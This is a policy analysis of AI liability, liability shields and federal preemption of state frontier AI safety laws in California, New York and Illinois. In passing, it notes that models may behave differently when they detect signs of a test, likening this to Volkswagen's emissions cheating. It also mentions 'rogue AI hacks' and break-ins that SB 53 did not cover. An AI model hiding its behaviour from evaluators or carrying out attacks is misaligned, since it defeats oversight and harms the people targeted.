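If Tern's model had helped someone attack a hospital in Lyon, the patient's family would therefore have a better chance than an American family. They would still need to show that the model was probably defective, and Tern would still argue that a criminal had misused a sound product. The hospital could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can.

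In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive, which might have helped the hospital by making fault and causation easier to prove in ordinary negligence claims. Businesses can bring these claims too. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses must now rely on each country's own negligence law, and they face the same difficulties of proof as an American plaintiff.

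### Harm that no company could pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, but most of that value would disappear if its model helped start a pandemic. Victims would recover a small fraction of their losses, and the company's owners would lose no more from a $16 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one.

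Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes to deal with this by charging companies in advance. He would hold developers strictly liable and let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to being much worse.

Suppose a careless release had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in harm, and the developer could pay at most $500 billion. The expected harm would be $200 million, but the developer would expect to pay only $50 million. If the same carelessness also had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident, a court could close the $150 million gap by adding $1.5 billion to the damages for that accident.

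The calculation depends on probabilities that nobody knows how to measure. American courts would probably also resist the result. The Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the victim's actual loss, and $1.5 billion would be 25 times a hospital's loss of $60 million. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by writing a formula into a statute and sending part of the money to a public fund.

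Compulsory insurance is another way to make companies pay before a disaster. A developer with weak safeguards would face higher premiums, and an insurer could demand changes before covering a new model. Insurers would also have more reason to be careful than the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors, because an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money.

Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and they have none for AI catastrophes. Some are withdrawing from smaller AI risks too. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered wording that excludes claims over generative AI from general business coverage.

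Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance policies might not provide "sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic incident (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Anthropic warned in an amended filing of 10 November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm. Companies list even unlikely dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. It does suggest that a law requiring full coverage would be impossible to obey.

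Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the bill, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Above that limit, operators owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay. In return for the limit, operators give up many of their legal defenses after a major accident, so victims can collect without proving carelessness.

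A similar arrangement for AI would give companies a strong reason to watch one another, because each would pay for the others' mistakes. But the pool would have few members. If five frontier developers each promised $10 billion, it would hold $50 billion, which would cover the cost of a severe cyberattack but only a tiny part of the cost of a pandemic. For the largest harms, liability cannot replace rules that prevent the release of a dangerous model.

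### Shields for developers that follow the rules

Some lawmakers want to protect developers from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would give a developer immunity for mistakes its model made when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model, including its known limits, and must not have acted recklessly. If Tern's model suggested the wrong dose of a drug, the patient could sue the doctor who prescribed it, but not Tern. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI law as of 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images, so neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act had passed.

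Lummis's approach places responsibility on someone who can check each answer before acting on it. That makes sense for obvious errors, but a doctor cannot examine how a company trained its model and would pay for hidden faults that only the developer could have fixed.

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which leaves existing claims in place.

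Supporters of shields argue that developers need to know what the law requires of them. Even if a company has followed every published rule, a jury may find after a disaster that it could have taken some further precaution, and the verdict could destroy the company. A shield also gives companies a stronger reason to comply than small fines do.

Under the Illinois bill, a developer that carelessly contributed to 99 deaths could have owed damages to every family, but if one more person had died, it could have owed nothing. The conditions for avoiding liability were also easy to meet, since a developer can publish a report without showing that its model is safe.

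Since 2005, federal law has protected gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. A similar law for AI would end the case against Tern before anyone examined its safeguards.

Lawmakers could also choose something between full immunity and none. They could let courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, as the AI LEAD Act would, or presume that a compliant developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise. They could limit how much a compliant company must pay, as Congress did for nuclear operators, and require insurance up to that limit.

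In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" and calls for accountability for "severe harms". Khan, in her commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls this a stance rather than a standard. OpenAI did not define a severe harm, identify who could sue, or specify how careful a developer must be. It also did not say whether following the federal rules would protect a company completely or only count in its favor. OpenAI's wording could arguably allow a shield for developers that publish reports, like the one in Illinois, because that shield would not be a blanket one.

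### How a shield would change the preemption bargain

Most preemption proposals would leave generally applicable law in place, so the claims against Tern would survive if Congress preempted the three state frontier laws. State juries could still find that a developer should have done more than federal rules required, unless the verdict would obstruct the federal scheme, as it would have in *Geier*.

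Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) finds the same pattern in a Senate discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. The draft would impose a duty of care on developers and preempt certain state AI rules, but its clause preserving general law could leave considerable room for state claims. Because California's Unfair Competition Law is also a general law, such a clause might preserve even the suit that asks a state judge to stop all frontier development, although the companies would surely argue that Congress did not intend to give one state court that power.

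Some proposals would also let states keep writing new liability rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does not displace state law on liability for harm, so a state could probably make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The White House's March legislative framework was less favorable to victims. It proposed barring states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If "penalize" included awards of damages, the family would have no claim under state law, because a criminal carried out the attack.

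These differences affect how much each side gives up. If general law survives, supporters of state regulation lose specific rules on reports and audits but keep lawsuits as a safeguard if the federal duties prove too weak. A liability shield would remove that safeguard, so they could reasonably demand much stronger federal duties in exchange, such as a safety standard that models must meet before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation already refuses to accept any preemption unless state lawsuits survive.

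A liability shield would be especially valuable to developers if Congress added it to the July bill, which already protects licensed assessors from most lawsuits. If passing the assessment also protected the developer, and the model then helped someone kill thousands of people, the victims' families could sue only the attacker and perhaps the companies that deployed the model.

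## Whether differing state laws are a burden and whether states can enforce them

Most preemption proposals would still allow lawsuits under general law, so the dispute is mainly over rules that states write specifically for AI. Supporters of preemption claim that complying with different rules in different states costs developers a lot, and that states lack the staff and powers to oversee frontier models well.

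### How the three frontier laws differ

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model, a large frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, groups all three laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ on seven main points that affect what a large developer has to do, based on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

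| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | How to satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Detail in the safety framework | Describe the company's approach | Describe it "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 | Publish one detailed framework |
| Format of risk summaries | Not specified | Not specified | Machine-readable | Publish a machine-readable file |
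| Summaries of internal risks | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, unless the office agrees otherwise | Every three months, or another schedule that apparently needs the agency's agreement | Report every three months |
| Registration and fees | None | Every two years | Every year | File in both states and pay both fees |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Hire one auditor |
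| Whistleblower rules | Risk staff | None in the act | Risk staff, with wider protection under general law | Apply the Illinois rules to everyone |

None of these differences forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's. Each state's reporting form must cover the same four items, so a developer could send the same report to all three states by the shortest deadline.

The audit is probably the most expensive item in the table, but it doesn't duplicate anything in California or New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises developers that a "single integrated program" can cover all three states. Law firms earn money from complicated rules, so Crowell & Moring had little reason to understate the difficulty of complying.

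The laws are alike partly because states coordinated without Congress. When Governor Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment brought New York's law into line with California's but removed New York's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

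State laws with the same wording may still come to impose different requirements. Three attorneys general could disagree about whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a cautious company would have to follow the broadest reading everywhere. New York's office can also write regulations that the other two states do not have.

Future statutes could cause more serious conflicts. In November, California officials recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The Governor also announced a recommendation that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement. If California capped it at one level and New York at another, a developer would have to build its next model under the lower cap or keep that work out of the stricter state. The argument for preemption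 is therefore stronger for the laws states may pass than for the three they have passed, and those future laws are also the ones Bullock most wants to keep possible.

### What the patchwork figures count

When President Trump signed his December 2025 order, the White House said that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. Most bills never become law, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. These included a North Dakota law against using an AI-powered robot to stalk someone and an Oregon law that bars AI systems from using the title of nurse.

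Only two of the laws that governors signed that year, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, imposed catastrophic-risk duties on frontier developers. Many of the others concern chatbots, hiring software or deepfakes, and they often apply to people or companies other than frontier developers. A hiring law mainly affects employers and the companies that sell them screening tools, and a deepfake law usually punishes the person who makes or spreads the image.

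Frontier developers do face some of these other rules. OpenAI, for example, sells a chatbot directly to the public, so it has to follow chatbot laws in many states. Those laws can differ in which users they cover and what warnings they require. Together, they could be a considerable burden, even if each one is easy to follow.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave nearly all of the burden of differing state laws in place, because it would mainly displace state rules that already match. The count of 1,000 bills better supports a measure like the 2025 moratorium, which would have covered most of them.

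### Estimates of compliance costs

Will Rinehart, a researcher at AEI, which receives money from foundations, companies and individuals, made one of the few estimates of the work needed to comply with a frontier law. In 2025 he asked several AI chatbots how many hours a company would need to comply with the RAISE Act, then still a bill. Their answers ranged from about 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 in later years.

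At $200 an hour, the highest of those figures comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. The method is crude, and the chatbots' estimates varied widely. Rinehart also estimated the costs of a version that New York later weakened. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be about 1% of that company's revenue.

Larger cost estimates concern other kinds of law. Economists commissioned by California's privacy regulator estimated that its proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost roughly 52,000 businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, an average of $67,000 each. The regulator later narrowed the rules, which cut the estimate by more than half. Bullock thought the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have displaced some of these rules, but the July bill probably would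 not.

The most widely quoted estimate of what a patchwork of state laws would cost is also about privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include large technology companies, estimated that separate privacy laws in all fifty states could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. Privacy laws can apply to any business that keeps customer records, from airlines to dentists, while only a handful of companies train frontier models.

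Calculating what preemption would save requires knowing how much the second and third frontier laws cost a company that already complied with the first, which none of these estimates measures. It also requires subtracting the cost of the federal replacement. Under the July bill, a very large developer would save two registrations and some duplicate reports but would have to pay for an IVO as well as an annual audit, so its compliance costs could easily rise.

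The paperwork may matter more to smaller developers. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some could come from companies with less than $500 million in revenue, but the basic transparency report these companies owe for each model should be cheap to produce.

Several leading developers have supported the state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill. According to Crowell & Moring, OpenAI called Illinois's law "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" and said the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework".

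Their support suggests that the laws are affordable for companies that already publish safety frameworks. It does not show that those companies want many more state laws. OpenAI still wants Congress to override state rules on frontier safety once a federal system exists. Others in the industry have been more hostile. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, when he ran for Congress.

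### Staff, rulemaking and reach

Bullock argues that effective technical oversight needs more expertise, money and legal authority than states have. He thinks Illinois at its best could handle far less regulation of this kind than the federal government at its worst. He considers the Illinois audit provisions well designed but doubts the state can run such a program for technology companies based elsewhere.

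States have started to hire. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) handles SB 53 filings through its cybersecurity center, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 while at Oxford, now works for the office. Competing for such people is hard. Of the report's other contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, has gone to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI.

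New York's office is newer, and Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire only this year. But large developers must share its operating costs, so the state legislature would not have to take money from services such as schools to pay for AI inspectors. A budget of $20 million, for example, would be enough for dozens of specialists, and if five companies split it equally, each would pay $4 million.

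The three states have very different powers to write rules. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations only to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment lists how detailed safety frameworks must be among the choices California still has to make. No state agency can set a binding rule on this under SB 53, which is why xAI's sparse framework is hard to challenge.

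Illinois has the weakness Bullock describes, since SB 315 gives no agency a general power to write rules. His argument is much less convincing for New York, whose office may adopt regulations to implement the whole act. The office could, for example, specify how much a framework must contain to describe a company's practices "in detail". It may also consider requiring information after an incident. A developer could sue if the office exceeded its powers, and nobody can judge how well the office uses them until the act takes effect in January.

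California can sue the major AI developers and serve them with demands for documents more easily than other states can, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. New York and Illinois would have to regulate these companies from a distance, but New York has done this before. In 2022 its Department of Financial Services fined the cryptocurrency business of Robinhood, a California company, $30 million, partly over weak cybersecurity. Robinhood needed a license from the department to do business in New York. The department will have less power over AI developers, because the RAISE Act requires them only to file a statement and pay a fee.

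State regulators can also do difficult technical work if they have enough time. In 2015, engineers at the California Air Resources Board kept retesting Volkswagen diesel cars until the company admitted that its software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. AI evaluators face a similar problem, since models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test. But the board had been regulating air pollution for almost fifty years by then, whereas SB 53 is less than a year old.

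### California's first eleven months

California appears not to have announced any penalties under SB 53 so far. This is weak evidence about whether the state can enforce the law, because investigations can be confidential and a law that mostly requires companies to publish information may produce few obvious violations.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

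To resolve such a dispute, the Attorney General would need staff who can read a safety framework closely and judge what a model can do. The case also shows an advantage of enforcing published promises, because an outside group could compare OpenAI's conduct with its own document. But a company that loses such a dispute can respond by writing a vaguer framework.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted faster under other laws. His office sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January over sexualized images its chatbot Grok had produced, and was still investigating in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Bonta was also building an AI accountability program. The images were much easier to investigate than a catastrophic risk would be, because anyone could see them, while evidence of a dangerous capability may exist only on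 a developer's servers.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the summer's break-ins, which is a problem with the statute more than with the people enforcing it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, considers that gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A federal agency with a large engineering staff would have had the same trouble if Congress had given it California's definition of an incident.

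California is now trying to build more of the system that Bullock says states lack. Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813, a law on IVOs. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, were among four experts who advised on the November recommendations.

Those recommendations would require much more of the state than SB 53 does. Officials can file an incident report without understanding the model, but they could not sensibly cap recursive self-improvement without knowing how much of a company's research its models were doing. California can probably administer its current disclosure law, but Bullock's doubts apply more strongly to the law its officials now want.

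### What Washington can do without Congress

The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force can sue states, but it must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Colorado, its best-known target, replaced the disputed law before a court ruled on either the department's suit or xAI's. As of 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still listed it as an open question whether the task force would win a ruling before Congress passed a statute.

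Neither Colorado's law nor California's training-data law was a frontier safety law. xAI challenged the California law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That complaint would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. No challenge to any of the three frontier laws appears to have produced a ruling.

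Developers could challenge state AI laws under the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. A developer could argue that Illinois effectively regulates how a company in San Francisco builds models for the whole country.

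The Supreme Court made that argument much weaker in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians ate came from other states. Farmers complained that California was dictating how the whole industry raised pigs. The court ruled against them, holding that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. California had lost the slaughterhouse case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, because Congress had expressly barred states from adding their own rules, which it has not done for AI.

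The argument that a state law discriminates against other states is stronger, but it would not achieve much here. The RAISE Act exempts accredited universities "in New York State" when they do academic research, but does not exempt a university in Massachusetts. A court might find that unconstitutional. It could then strike out the exemption, or extend it to other universities, and leave the duties on OpenAI and Google in force.

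The First Amendment may be the more serious threat. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it thought the state was forcing them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could claim that SB 53 similarly forces it to give an opinion about catastrophic risk. California would answer that SB 53 requires a company to describe its own safety practices, much as other laws do for drugs or cars. California's argument seems better, but the state could more easily defend requiring the factual parts of a framework than the judgments about how dangerous a model might become.

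The federal government can also threaten to withhold money. Under the December order, a state could lose the part of its federal broadband grant that it does not need for building networks. California's entire grant is about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of one year's state budget, so the state could afford to lose it. A poorer state with many unconnected homes might give in sooner. States could argue in court that the executive branch cannot add grant conditions that Congress did not authorize.

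Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given them power over the subject. The order told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace state rules. Crowell & Moring wrote in July that the commission had yet to act and might not have the authority. The FCC lost a similar dispute over net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It repealed those rules in 2017 and tried to stop states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that the commission could not bar state rules in a field where it had said it lacked the power to regulate, and California's law took effect.

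The Federal Trade Commission's draft statement is an even weaker means of preemption, because a policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and does not bind judges. The commission aimed it at laws like Colorado's. SB 53 does not regulate what a company's model says about hiring or lending, so the commission would need a different legal theory to preempt it.

EPIC has opposed each of these moves. The day after Trump signed the order, Butler called it "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now". EPIC is right that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can cancel a state statute by announcement. That argument helps states less if the Justice Department sues, because a court can strike down a state law.

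CAISI could reduce duplicate reporting without preempting state laws by writing incident-reporting guidance that matches the state rules. California and New York could then accept that guidance in place of their own rules.

Political pressure may so far have done as much as any legal theory to stop state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill did not pass. The administration has much less influence over Democrats, who control the legislatures of all three states that have enacted frontier laws.
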